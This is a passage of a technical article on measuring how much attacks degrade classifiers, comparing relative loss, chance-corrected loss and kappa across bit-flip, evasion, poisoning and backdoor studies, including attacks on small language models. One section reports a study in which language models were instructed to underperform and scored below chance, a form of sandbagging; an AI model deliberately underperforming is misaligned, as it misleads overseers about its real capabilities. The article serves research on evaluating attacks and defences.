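With c = 11.2% and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.112 × 0.888 / 1,000), or about 1 point. A single score of 12% is therefore no evidence that a model is better than chance. The 13.4% that Abumandour and colleagues report for ResNet50 is stronger evidence, because it is 2.2 standard errors above 11.2% and random guessing would score that high less than 2% of the time. It is also a median, so at least half of the attacked versions scored 13.4% or more. The typical attacked ResNet50 probably still used its input a little.

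Another method is to shuffle the test labels. In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell from brain recordings which of ten digits a person was imagining. Their test set had 1,000 recordings, 100 for each digit. They kept the network's answers fixed, shuffled the correct labels 100,000 times and calculated the accuracy each time. The median accuracy was 10.0%, and 99% of the shuffles gave 12.2% or less, so an accuracy of at least 12.3% counted as better than chance at the 1% level. The network scored 22.6%.

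Shuffling also accounts for how often the model predicts each class. The filter that scored 88% labelled 780 emails ordinary and 220 spam. With shuffled labels, its expected accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.22, or 72.4%, with a standard deviation of less than 1 point. Its actual accuracy of 88% is far higher, so the test would show that the filter still uses the emails. Comparing its accuracy with the 90% achieved by always predicting the most common class would miss this. If a model always predicts the same class, shuffling doesn't change its accuracy, and the test correctly finds no sign that the model uses its input.

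These tests can show that a model is better than chance, but a negative result does not prove that the model has reached chance, especially on a small test set. Suppose an attacked model gets 15 of 100 images right on a balanced ten-class test. Random guessing does at least that well about 7% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would not distinguish the model from guessing. But the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 9% to 24%, so it might still be more than twice as accurate as guessing. A researcher who wants to show that an attack destroyed a model should report the upper end of this interval and check that it is close to c.

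Many bit-flip researchers use a fixed cut-off instead. Rakin and colleagues count the flips needed to bring accuracy below 11% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.2% on ImageNet. On the full test sets, these cut-offs compare with chance as follows:

| Cut-off | Chance rate | Test images | Standard error at chance | Gap above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% on CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10,000 | 0.30 points | 3.3 standard errors |
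| 0.2% on ImageNet | 0.1% | 50,000 | 0.014 points | 7.1 standard errors |

A model can pass either cut-off and still be measurably better than guessing. The five ImageNet networks in *DeepHammer* would all pass, although they classified about 80 to 95 images correctly and guessing would average 50. This hardly matters in practice, because a network whose accuracy has fallen from 70% to 0.19% is useless. The ImageNet cut-off is looser than the CIFAR-10 one as a multiple of the chance rate but stricter in percentage points, so passing one is not equivalent to passing the other.

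Fixed cut-offs become unreliable on smaller test sets. On 1,000 ImageNet images, an accuracy below 0.2% means at most one correct answer. Random guessing would miss this cut-off about a quarter of the time, while a model with a true accuracy of 0.3% would meet it about a fifth of the time. Requiring accuracy at or below the chance rate c is also unreliable, because a model that guesses randomly on 1,000 images from ten equal classes would score above 10% in nearly half of all trials. It is better to state a margin above c and choose a test set large enough to measure it.

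Yauney and Mimno point out that the best of many random guessers will beat the ordinary chance rate. On a two-class test with 100 examples, the best of ten uniform guessers has an expected accuracy of 57.5%. By symmetry, the worst of ten would average 42.5%. A researcher who tries ten attacks on such a small test and reports only the lowest accuracy may therefore get a result well below 50% by luck alone. With 1,000 examples, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to reach 57.5%.

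The same selection can inflate A0. Yauney and Mimno tested six language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts for each result. Of the 255 results that beat the ordinary chance rate, 56 did not beat the expected best of the same number of random guessers. If a model's A0 is one of those 56, the model may have had no real accuracy above chance for an attack to remove.

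## Correcting the loss for chance

An attack can completely destroy a model's ability to classify and still leave it some accuracy, because a model that guesses gets some answers right. Relative prediction loss is not adjusted for these correct guesses, so its highest value for such an attack depends on the test set.

Suppose an attack only destroys information, as when bit flips scramble a network until its answers no longer depend on the input. On a fairly balanced test set, the network's accuracy then ends up near the chance rate c. The largest drop to expect is about A0 − c, and the largest relative loss is about:

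ceiling = (A0 − c) / A0 = 1 − c/A0

| Balanced test set | Chance rate | Ceiling if A0 = 60% | Ceiling if A0 = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 50% | 17% | 44% |
| Four classes | 25% | 58% | 72% |
| Ten classes | 10% | 83% | 89% |
| 1,000 classes | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

If a model starts at 90% accuracy, a relative loss of 44% brings it down to about 50%. That is no better than random guessing on a two-class test, but it is only half of the possible drop to chance on a ten-class test, where random guessing gives 10%.

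The ceiling is approximate, since a wrecked model that always predicts one of the rarer classes scores somewhat below c. The ceiling does not apply to attacks that steer inputs towards wrong classes, as many evasion attacks do, because these can reduce accuracy to zero.

### The corrected formula

Dividing the actual drop by the largest drop that destruction alone would cause gives the chance-corrected loss:

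chance-corrected loss = (A0 − A1) / (A0 − c)

The corrected loss is the relative loss divided by its ceiling. It is also the relative loss of the model's advantage over guessing, which is A0 − c before the attack and A1 − c afterwards. The difference between the two is A0 − A1, because c cancels.

A value of 0 means the attack left accuracy unchanged, and a value of 1 means accuracy fell exactly to c. In the invented ten-class task, model A's accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, losing 45 of its 80 points above chance, or 56%. The stronger attack on model B cut its accuracy from 50% to 10%, removing all 40 of its points above chance. Model B's corrected loss is therefore 100%, compared with a relative loss of 80%.

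The corrected loss is undefined when A0 equals c. This is useful because a model that does no better than chance has no accuracy above chance for an attack to remove. On a balanced test, for example, a constant predictor gets 0/0 instead of a perfect zero. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the uncorrected ratio A1/A0 and avoids rewarding useless models by comparing only networks with similar clean accuracies.

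The correction does not help with the retrained version of model A, which scores 45% with or without the attack. Its corrected and relative losses are both zero, so A0 still has to be reported beside the ratio.

### Cohen's kappa and rescaled benchmark scores

Cohen's kappa is an older statistic that measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. For a classifier, the "raters" are the model and the correct labels:

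κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the model's accuracy and p_e is the accuracy expected by chance. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), a study of whether simple features predict benchmark answers, uses kappa because its datasets have different numbers of labels and therefore different chance levels. If p_e equals c both before and after an attack, the share of kappa that the attack removes equals the corrected loss, because the 1 − c denominators cancel.

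In Cohen's version, however, p_e depends on the model's answers. It is the sum of p_i × q_i over the classes, where q_i is now the share of inputs that the model assigns to class i. An attack that makes the model choose one class more often changes p_e as well as accuracy.

The two calculations can differ widely on unbalanced data. Suppose that out of 1,000 emails, the 98% spam filter missed 10 spam messages and blocked 10 ordinary ones. Its p_e is 82% and its kappa is 0.89. After the attack, the filter scores 88%, catching all the spam but blocking 120 ordinary emails. Its p_e is then 72.4%, and its kappa falls by 36% to 0.57. With c set to 90%, the rate of the most common class, the corrected loss is 10/8, or 125%, because the filter now scores below c. Kappa gives the more sensible result here, since the filter still separates spam from ordinary email quite well. But calculating kappa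 requires counts of the model's predictions, which a reader cannot get from A0 and A1.

Benchmark designers use a similar correction to make tests with different chance rates comparable. They rescale a score as (score − c) / (1 − c), where c is the chance rate, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. In Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, which documents a language model leaderboard, a score of 60% on four-option questions becomes 46.7%. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the same formula but sets c to the accuracy of the best constant answer.

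The usual justification assumes that a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest with accuracy c. Its overall accuracy is then K + (1 − K) × c, and solving for K gives the rescaled score. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gets the same result by adding one point for each right answer and deducting 1/(m − 1) for each wrong one, where m is the number of options. With four options, a guesser gains a point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise, which averages to zero.

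On this account, the corrected loss is the share of K that the attack removed. Real models also have partial knowledge, such as when they can rule out two of the four options, so K is a convenient summary rather than a literal count of known answers.

### What studies of attacks report

Few researchers apply the corrected loss to attacks, although some have noticed the problem it addresses. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, measured robustness as the average accuracy over a range of attack strengths, divided by clean accuracy. They noted that this measure was fair only because both of their datasets had ten classes, and that it would be misleading if chance accuracy were 50% on one dataset and 10% on another. For such cases, instead of subtracting c, they suggested using d′, a measure from signal detection theory of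 how well an observer tells categories apart.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, apply the correction to corrupted text. They removed whole classes of words, such as all nouns, from language tests. This is not an attack, because they did not choose the words to lower accuracy the most. They measure the share of above-chance performance that a model retains, (A1 − c) / (A0 − c), which is one minus the corrected loss.

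Their results include a case where the correction matters. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so c is 33.3%. RTE asks only whether it follows, so c is 50%. When the nouns were missing, Mistral Large 3 kept 36% of its advantage over guessing on MNLI and 17% on RTE, which gives the following losses:

| Test | A0 | Relative loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
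| MNLI | 80.7% | 38% | 64% |
| RTE | 85.6% | 35% | 83% |

The relative losses are nearly equal, but the model lost much more of its advantage over random guessing on RTE than on MNLI. RTE has only 277 questions, so the 83% is uncertain by about 17 points either way. The difference between RTE and MNLI is still probably real.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that a shift towards one answer can exaggerate the loss. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI questions, up from 52%, and kept only 22% of its advantage. When they corrected for any constant preference by subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest, the model kept 49%. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from a change in which answer the model favoured. Bit flips also often push a network towards one class, so even when the corrected loss is 100% and no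 accuracy above chance remains, the network's internal scores may still carry some information about the input.

Most bit-flip studies report only whether accuracy reached chance, or how many flips it took. *RA-BNN* (2021) counts the flips needed to reduce accuracy to random guessing and reports the best of three rounds. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) treats an error rate of 90% on ten classes as the end point. *SBFA* (2025), on language models, gives the accuracies before and after the attack and counts the single flips that each push accuracy below a threshold set for the task. In its tests of a defence, *DeepNcode* (2024) records only attacks that brought accuracy below the desired level, so those results cannot show how much damage a typical attempt does.

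### CoarseHammer and its ten models

The bit-flip study by Abumandour and colleagues contains enough data to calculate both ratios. Their attack, CoarseHammer, targets the few parameters that a compressed model still stores at high precision. They tested it on five image classifiers, one spoken-word classifier (DS-CNN) and four small language models answering four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They scored each model on 1,000 examples and counted a run as successful if accuracy ended at or below c.

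In simulations where every chosen bit flipped, they ran the attack 1,000 times on each model. It brought the six classifiers to chance in at least 89.8% of runs, with a limit of 32 flips, and the language models in at least 81.5%, with a limit of 64. They then attacked the models on a real server, where the attacker controls less. The table gives the median accuracy from that experiment, and the last three columns are recalculated from it:

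| Model | A0 | c | A1 | Relative loss | Ceiling | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 78.0% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | 95.9% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 89% | 88% | 101% |
| ResNet50 | 96.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| DenseNet121 | 82.2% | 11.2% | 11.5% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 41% | 41% | 99% |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.6% | 9.0% | 90% | 90% | 101% |
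| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 59% | 59% | 100% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 61% | 61% | 100% |

The corrected losses run only from 97% to 101%, so by this measure the attack worked about equally well on all the models. The relative losses run from 41% to 90%, but almost all of that variation came from the ceilings, which depend on the test set and the starting accuracy.

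ResNet50 shows the difference most clearly. It has the lowest corrected loss of the ten models because it is the only one that stayed more than half a point above chance, yet it has the third-highest relative loss.

Relative loss can rank a partly damaged model as more damaged than a completely ruined one. Suppose a model's accuracy on a balanced ten-class test falls from 78% to 30%. Its relative loss is 48/78, or 62%, compared with MobileNetV1's 41%. But the ten-class model is still three times as accurate as guessing and has a corrected loss of 48/68, or 71%, while MobileNetV1 has lost practically all its accuracy above chance. Such reversals can happen only when the ceilings differ. They are most likely between test sets with different chance rates, but different starting accuracies on one test set can also cause them.

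The corrected loss also adds something to a count of successful runs. In another experiment, Abumandour and colleagues kept training the models during the attack, which partly repaired the damage to two of them:

| Model | Runs that reached chance | Mean accuracy, before and after | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 92% | 94.7% to 16.4% | 94% |
| ResNet50 | 44% | 96.1% to 24.6% | 84% |

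The attack removed 84% of ResNet50's average advantage over random guessing, even though it succeeded less than half as often on that model. Many of the runs counted as failures must therefore have reduced its accuracy substantially.

The success criterion can also change which attack looks best. The researchers compared CoarseHammer with three earlier attacks on 24 combinations of six models and four simulated kinds of memory. CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to chance most often in all 24. When they required only a 10% relative loss, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in four combinations, and B3FA, another earlier attack, did better in one. A 10% relative loss also removes a different share of the advantage over guessing depending on the model, 11% for ResNet18 and 24% for MobileNetV1.

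### Rereading the 2019 results

Hong and colleagues found single flips that could remove over 90% of any model's accuracy, and they reported relative drops of up to 99% from a practical attack. The meaning of these figures depends on the dataset.

Their 1,000-class models started at 57% to 80% accuracy, so their ceilings were 99.8% or 99.9%. A 90% relative drop would leave AlexNet, the weakest, at 5.7%, or 57 times the chance rate, and a 99% drop would still leave it at nearly six times chance.

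The ten-class models started at 80% to 99% accuracy. Reducing them to chance accuracy (c = 10%) would give a relative drop of between 87.5% and 89.9%, so a drop of over 90% is more than destroying information should achieve. Uneven class sizes may explain the excess for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Only 892 of its 10,000 test images are fives, so a damaged network that predicts "5" every time scores 8.9%, a relative drop of 91% for a model that started at 99%.

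The CIFAR-10 sample had exactly 100 images of each class, so always giving the same answer would score 10%. Luck may explain these drops, because a network that answers at random would score 8% or less on 1,000 images about 2% of the time, and the researchers searched at least hundreds of thousands of parameters for the worst result. Some flips may also have steered answers away from the correct class. In any case, a drop of about 90% leaves these models no better than chance, while the same drop would leave the 1,000-class models with about a tenth of their advantage over chance. A 99% drop would require a ten-class model to score below 1%, so the higher headline figure almost certainly comes from ImageNet.

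### Models that start near chance

The corrected loss becomes unreliable when A0 is close to c, because the denominator is small and uncertain. Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions falls from 30% to 27%. Since c is 25%, the model has lost 3 of its 5 points above chance, which is a corrected loss of 60%. But each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so both the 3 and the 5 could easily be far off.

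Fieller's theorem gives confidence limits for a ratio when both the numerator and denominator are uncertain. If the errors in A0 and A1 are independent, the 95% interval for this corrected loss runs from −34% to 116%, so the attack might have slightly improved the model's accuracy or reduced it to chance. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 51% on the same questions also has a corrected loss of 60%, but its interval is only about 55% to 65%.

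The independence assumption is often wrong because both accuracies are usually measured on the same questions. If 150 of the weak model's 300 correct answers stayed correct under the attack, the interval becomes −7% to 120%, which is hardly more useful. A larger test set would narrow the interval, but for a model like this one it is better to report the relative loss or the drop in percentage points, and to note that the model barely beat guessing before the attack.

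### Resampling items and runs

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw items from the test set at random until there are as many as in the original. Return each item after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate A0, A1 and the corrected loss on the drawn items, always keeping an item's results before and after the attack together.
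3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the calculated losses is the confidence interval.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use 1,000 resamples of this kind for their intervals. The results need to stay paired because some questions are easy for a model with or without the attack, so the researcher has to save the result for each item. If c is the share of the most common class in the sample, the researcher should also recalculate c for each resample.

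When a dataset contains several altered versions of each question, the versions are not independent, so a researcher should draw whole questions with all their versions. Drawing the versions separately would usually make the interval too narrow.

Attacks that involve random choices add a second source of variation, because each run damages the model differently. To include it, the researcher draws random sets of both runs and items in each repetition. Extra runs cannot make up for a small test set. Abumandour and colleagues scored every run on the same 1,000 images, so even with unlimited runs, the choice of images would leave ResNet50's corrected loss of 97% uncertain by about 2.5 points either way.

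Bootstrap intervals can also be unreliable near chance. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) finds this problem when the denominator's mean is close to zero, even with a few thousand observations. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, recommends the standard bootstrap only if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. The model that started at 30% just passes this test, at 1.45/5, or 0.29, so an estimate can pass and still be imprecise. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that simple bootstrap intervals are also often inaccurate on small and moderate samples when accuracy itself is close to 0 or 1. This could affect a 1,000-class model that gets only one or two answers right after an attack.

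### Averaging across datasets

Averaging corrected losses gives the least reliable ones too much influence. In this invented example, one attack hits a model on three test sets:

| Test set | c | A0 | A1 | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Two classes | 50% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Four options | 25% | 27% | 30% | −150% |

The attack did heavy damage wherever the model worked, but the average of −17% would mean that the attack improved the model. The −150% comes from a rise of 3 points that could easily be luck.

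The same problem occurs in other fields. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a platform for testing game-playing programs, describes scaling scores by a random player's score. In one game the random player scored close to zero, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became thousands after scaling. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) limits each task's normalised score to between −1 and 1 so that tasks with a small gap between the baseline and the reference result have less influence on the average.

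Limiting the values prevents absurd averages but introduces a bias. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) sets rescaled scores below chance to zero, and Hugging Face does the same. A model that guesses on 1,000 four-option questions would appear to be about half a percentage point above chance on average, because only its below-chance results are changed. If its accuracy before the attack was 5 points above chance, it would appear to have kept about a tenth of its advantage, even though it had lost all of it.

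It is safer to average the rescaled accuracies, (A − c) / (1 − c), before calculating a ratio. Their denominator doesn't depend on the model and is at least 50% on any balanced test, so a tiny denominator can't make one test set dominate the result. In the example, the average falls from 0.57 before the attack to 0.30 afterwards, a loss of 47%. The four-option test now has almost no influence, which is reasonable because the model barely beat chance on it before the attack.

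## Attacks that push accuracy below chance

The corrected loss uses the chance rate c as the bottom of its scale. This suits attacks that destroy information, but an evasion attack can push accuracy well below c, often to zero.

An evasion attacker usually knows the correct class of each image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the attacker then searches within the attack budget for the version of the image that the model handles worst. If every search succeeds, A1 is 0% however many classes there are. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), attacks reduced the accuracy of plane-versus-frog classifiers to far below the 50% expected from guessing.

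Two items in the checklist by Carlini and colleagues are consistent if chance is the highest accuracy a model should keep under unlimited distortion. One says that accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing when the attacker may distort images heavily, and the other says that the attack success rate should eventually reach 100%, which would leave no correct answers. An attacker with no limit can turn every image plain grey, so the model gives them all the same answer and scores chance accuracy, c, on a balanced test. The same attacker could lower accuracy further by replacing each dog with a cat. If accuracy stays above c at high distortion, the attack is probably faulty.

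### Corrected losses above 100%

MobileNetV1 started at 85.4% on the two-class Visual Wake Words test. If an evasion attack took it to zero, the corrected loss would be 85.4/35.4 = 2.41, or 241%. The arithmetic is right, but it is hard to say what losing 241% of an advantage means. The largest possible value is A0/(A0 − c), which depends heavily on the test set and the model:

| Balanced test set | A0 | Corrected loss if A1 = 0% | Relative loss |
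|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 60% | 600% | 100% |
| Two classes | 85.4% | 241% | 100% |
| Ten classes | 90% | 113% | 100% |
| 1,000 classes | 80% | 100.1% | 100% |

For these attacks, the correction creates the kind of distortion that it removes for bit flips. It can also mislead when the attack only partly works. Suppose the attacker fools half of the images that MobileNetV1 classified correctly and leaves its other predictions unchanged. A1 is then 42.7% and the corrected loss is 121%, which looks like a complete loss of accuracy even though half of the correct answers survived. The relative loss and the attack success rate are both 50%, which is much easier to interpret.

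The success rate needs a clear definition, though, because papers count different images. Dong and colleagues, like Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Zhao and Stamm (2021) studied stickers on road signs in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, and they count every attacked image that the model gets wrong. By their definition, an attack with no effect has a success rate equal to the model's ordinary error rate, 1 − A0, which is 40% for a model with 60% accuracy. Readers therefore need A0 to see how much the attack increased the error rate.

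Once A1 reaches zero, neither ratio can distinguish one model from another. Dong and colleagues give the example of two defences that reach zero accuracy, one after 10 steps of an attack and the other after 100. The second is more resistant, but both have a relative loss of 100%.

### What a score below chance reveals

Suppose a model scores 20% on 1,000 images from two equally common classes. Reversing every answer would raise its score to 80%, so its answers still carry a lot of information about the correct labels. The low score is very unlikely to be luck, because it is 19 standard errors below 50%. On an unbalanced test, a score below c doesn't by itself show that the answers carry information, because a model that always predicts a rare class also scores below c.

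Clinical psychologists use similar reasoning to detect people who fake an impairment. On a test with two options per question, someone who really cannot answer should get about half right. Someone who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small language models on questions with ten options (c = 10%), instructing them to pick the least likely option. On economics questions, this instruction lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 54.6% to 2.4% and Phi-3.5-mini's from 52.2% to 3.0%. To score that low, both models had to use what they knew about the right answers. The third model, Llama-3-8B, stayed above 10% in all four subjects tested.

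When the instruction was only to underperform, no model scored below chance in any subject. Llama's accuracy fell, but mainly because it favoured options E and F regardless of which answer was correct. A model that has the relevant knowledge can therefore underperform without scoring below chance. Cacioli also warns that low scores can have other causes, such as flaws in the software that extracts answers from a model's output.

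A low score gives less information about the correct answers when there are more classes. Someone who knows only that a model is usually wrong can reject each of its answers and guess among the other k − 1 classes, with an expected accuracy of (1 − A1)/(k − 1). This is 80% for the two-class model above, but only 11.1% for a ten-class model with A1 = 0%, barely above the 10% from ordinary guessing.

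Recovering more requires a pattern in the errors. In *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) looked for one in an attack that cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 97.35% to 1.40%. They attacked the training images and recorded which original classes tended to produce each wrong answer. This let them recover the true class of 39.80% of the attacked test images, compared with about 11% from guessing among the nine other classes.

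They then attacked three networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, where guessing among the other classes would be right 0.27% of the time. The ranges cover the three networks:

| How the attack chose the wrong class | Accuracy after the attack | True class recovered |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.10% to 0.17% | 0.27% to 0.33% |
| The class the model thought least likely | 0.00% to 0.03% | 5.00% to 5.15% |
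| Any class except the original answer | 14.25% to 16.72% | 12.26% to 12.52% |

The first two attacks both left almost no correct answers, but the true class was about 18 times easier to recover than by guessing after one attack and practically impossible to recover after the other. Accuracy alone does not show this difference. In the last row, the recovery method did worse than keeping the attacked model's answers.

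### Whether anyone can use the reversed answers

Reversal works best when the attack produces one fixed altered model. The owner can test that model on a few labelled examples, learn which correct class each wrong answer usually corresponds to, and convert the answers accordingly. The attacker cannot respond without altering the model again. An owner who noticed the problem would probably reload or retrain the model instead, but the wrong answers still contain information about the correct ones.

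Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, produced models of this kind by poisoning the training data. They changed every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, so that a separate, already trained network would misclassify it, but kept the original labels. A dog picture might contain faint features that networks associate with cats but still be labeled "dog". A ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to label real cats as dogs. It fitted 99.99% of the altered training images but scored 6.25% on ordinary test images, compared with 94.56% after normal training.

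With c at 10% and 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 6.25% is more than 12 standard errors below chance. The network had learned a regular set of wrong associations, even though its corrected loss of 104% is only slightly above the 100% that corresponds to chance accuracy. When the researchers pushed each class towards one fixed other class, the poisoned networks confused exactly those pairs.

Fowl and colleagues also relabeled the altered images with the classes the separate network had assigned to them and trained again, which raised accuracy to 75.69%. This confirms that the poisoned images still contained useful information about the classes. It does not measure how well translating the finished model's answers would work, because they changed the training labels instead. Poisoning of this kind does not always push accuracy below chance. On ImageNet, their strongest version left accuracy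 at 1.45%, more than 14 times the chance rate.

For evasion, reversal fails as soon as the attacker learns about it. If the owner of a two-class model with A0 = 90% and A1 = 20% reverses every answer, accuracy rises to 80% on attacked images but falls to 10% on ordinary ones. The attacker can then stop altering images, which leaves the reversed model at 10%, below the original's 20% under attack. The owner could reverse only the answers to images that look altered, but the attacker would then try to fool the detector. Reversal illustrates why Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it.

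The attacker also uses the correct label to choose each change, so some of the information in the wrong answers comes from the attacker. A very low A1 under evasion therefore shows that the model still responds to its input, but not that the owner could recover the right answers. A universal perturbation is closer to a fixed altered model. Every image receives the same pattern, so the model and the pattern together behave like one new model, and reversing its answers can work until the attacker changes the pattern.

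### Language models that stop giving valid answers

A language model can score below chance without systematically choosing wrong options. If it has to write its answer, it may write something that is not one of the options.

The bit-flip results in *SBFA* probably include many cases of this. After a single flip, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71% to 0% on MMLU's four-option questions and from 94% to 0% on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. A model that still answered "positive" or "negative" every time could score 0% only by labelling every sentence backwards, so it is much more likely that the damaged model had stopped giving either answer.

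Two other observations fit this explanation. Bit flips chosen to ruin MMLU scores left two other models with 32% and 41% accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions. The standard testing tool used for ARC-Easy normally compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, so it always selects one of them. The two tests also differ in content, so the scoring method may not fully explain the results. *BitHydra* (2025), a study of bit flips that make language models write extremely long answers, found that outputs after an earlier bit-flip attack often contained meaningless symbols.

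*SBFA* counts an attack as successful once accuracy falls below 25% on MMLU or 50% on SST-2. Any bit flip that makes the model write gibberish meets this criterion, even if the model could still rank the options correctly. A score just below the threshold could also come from random guessing. One attack on Gemma3-12B ended at 43% on SST-2, which a random guesser could plausibly score on the 100 examples used.

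Researchers can separate these cases by counting the valid answers. Suppose two damaged models each get 100 of 1,000 four-option questions right:

| Model | Valid answers | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 100 | 10% | 25% |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |

Model A sometimes gives no answer and otherwise guesses at random. If the correct options are evenly spread, Model B is wrong much more often than random guessing would be. Only B's score suggests that the model still has information about the correct answers.

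For a model that writes its own answers, zero is a better floor than the random-guess baseline c, because invalid answers are marked wrong. Using c = 25% for Qwen2.5-7B's drop in MMLU accuracy would give a corrected loss of 154%. The relative loss is 100%, and the share of invalid answers would help explain that loss.

### Targeted attacks

The success rate of a targeted attack is the share of attacked inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. A higher rate means a stronger attack. The baseline is the rate at which the model gives that label by mistake without an attack, which is neither zero nor the chance rate.

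Dey and Islam (2026) measured this floor in a study of backdoors, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model give the attacker's label whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attack they studied changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10's training data and none of the images. They tested it on 1,000 images of one class with the trigger added, and counted how many the model assigned to the attacker's class.

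To find the floor, they trained a model on the correct labels and gave it the same kind of test. It called trucks deer at a rate of 0.001, or one in a thousand, and called dogs cats at a rate of 0.061. They then measured the attack with and without a defence that deletes suspicious training examples:

| True class and attacker's label | Floor | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
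| Truck to deer | 0.1% | 99.73% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | 6.1% | 94.67% | 24.30% |

A success rate of 6% would mean that the dog-to-cat attack had no visible effect, but for truck to deer it would be about 60 times the floor. Dey and Islam therefore say that success rates for different pairs are not comparable without the floor. Subtracting the floor also makes the defence look more effective. The 24.30% success rate that remains with the defence is about a quarter of the original rate, but after subtracting 6.1 points from both rates, 18.2 of the original 88.6 points remain, or about a fifth.

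The floor should be the rate at which an undamaged model assigns the target label to the same images, including any trigger, because the trigger alone might confuse that model. The ordinary chance rate, which is 10% with ten equal classes, would be too high because a good model almost never mistakes a truck for a deer.

For some evasion tests, a reader can calculate the floor from A0. Dong and colleagues chose each image's target label at random from the k − 1 wrong classes. An unattacked model misclassifies a fraction 1 − A0 of the images, and each error has a 1/(k − 1) chance of matching the target, so the expected floor is (1 − A0)/(k − 1). Their CIFAR-10 models had pristine accuracies from 66.3% to 94.1%, which gives floors from 3.7% down to 0.7%. If an attacker instead chose one label for the whole test set and included images that belong to that class, the floor on ten equally sized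 classes would be around 10%.

### Matching the measure to the attack

The floors below are for A1, except in the last row, where the floor is for the targeted success rate.

| Attack | Natural floor | Most readable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted evasion with a separate change for each input | 0% | Attack success rate on initially correct inputs, or relative loss |
| Bit flips that scramble a classifier | About c | Corrected loss |
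| Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy | About c if the model learns nothing useful, lower if it learns wrong associations | Corrected loss down to c; below that, A1 beside c |
| Bit flips in a language model that writes its answers | 0% | Relative loss, with the share of valid answers |
| Targeted evasion or a backdoor | How often an unattacked model already gives the attacker's label | Targeted success rate beside its floor |

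## Attack effort and comparison with random damage

Relative loss depends only on A0 and A1, and corrected loss depends only on those and c. Neither measures how much the attacker had to change, know or compute. An attack that flips 10 bits and one that flips 10 million get the same score if they reduce a classifier to the same accuracy, although the first is far stronger.

### What the attacker knows

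Dong and colleagues distinguish four levels of knowledge in evasion attacks. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters. A score-based attacker can only send inputs to the model and read the probabilities it returns, and a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted class. A transfer attacker prepares the attack on a substitute model without querying the real one.

The table shows the strongest attack tried at each of three of these levels on two CIFAR-10 models, one undefended (A0 = 92.6%) and one adversarially trained (A0 = 87.3%). Every attack could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps.

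| Attacker | Undefended: A1 | Relative loss | Defended: A1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.0% | 100% | 48.3% | 45% |
| Score-based | 0.0% | 100% | 48.6% | 44% |
| Transfer | 70.3% | 24% | 70.0% | 20% |

The score-based attacker did almost as much damage as the white-box attacker with far less knowledge of the model, but needed up to 20,000 queries. The two models look about equally fragile under the transfer attacks, and only the attacks that use more information about the model show how much adversarial training helped.

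### Thirteen chosen flips

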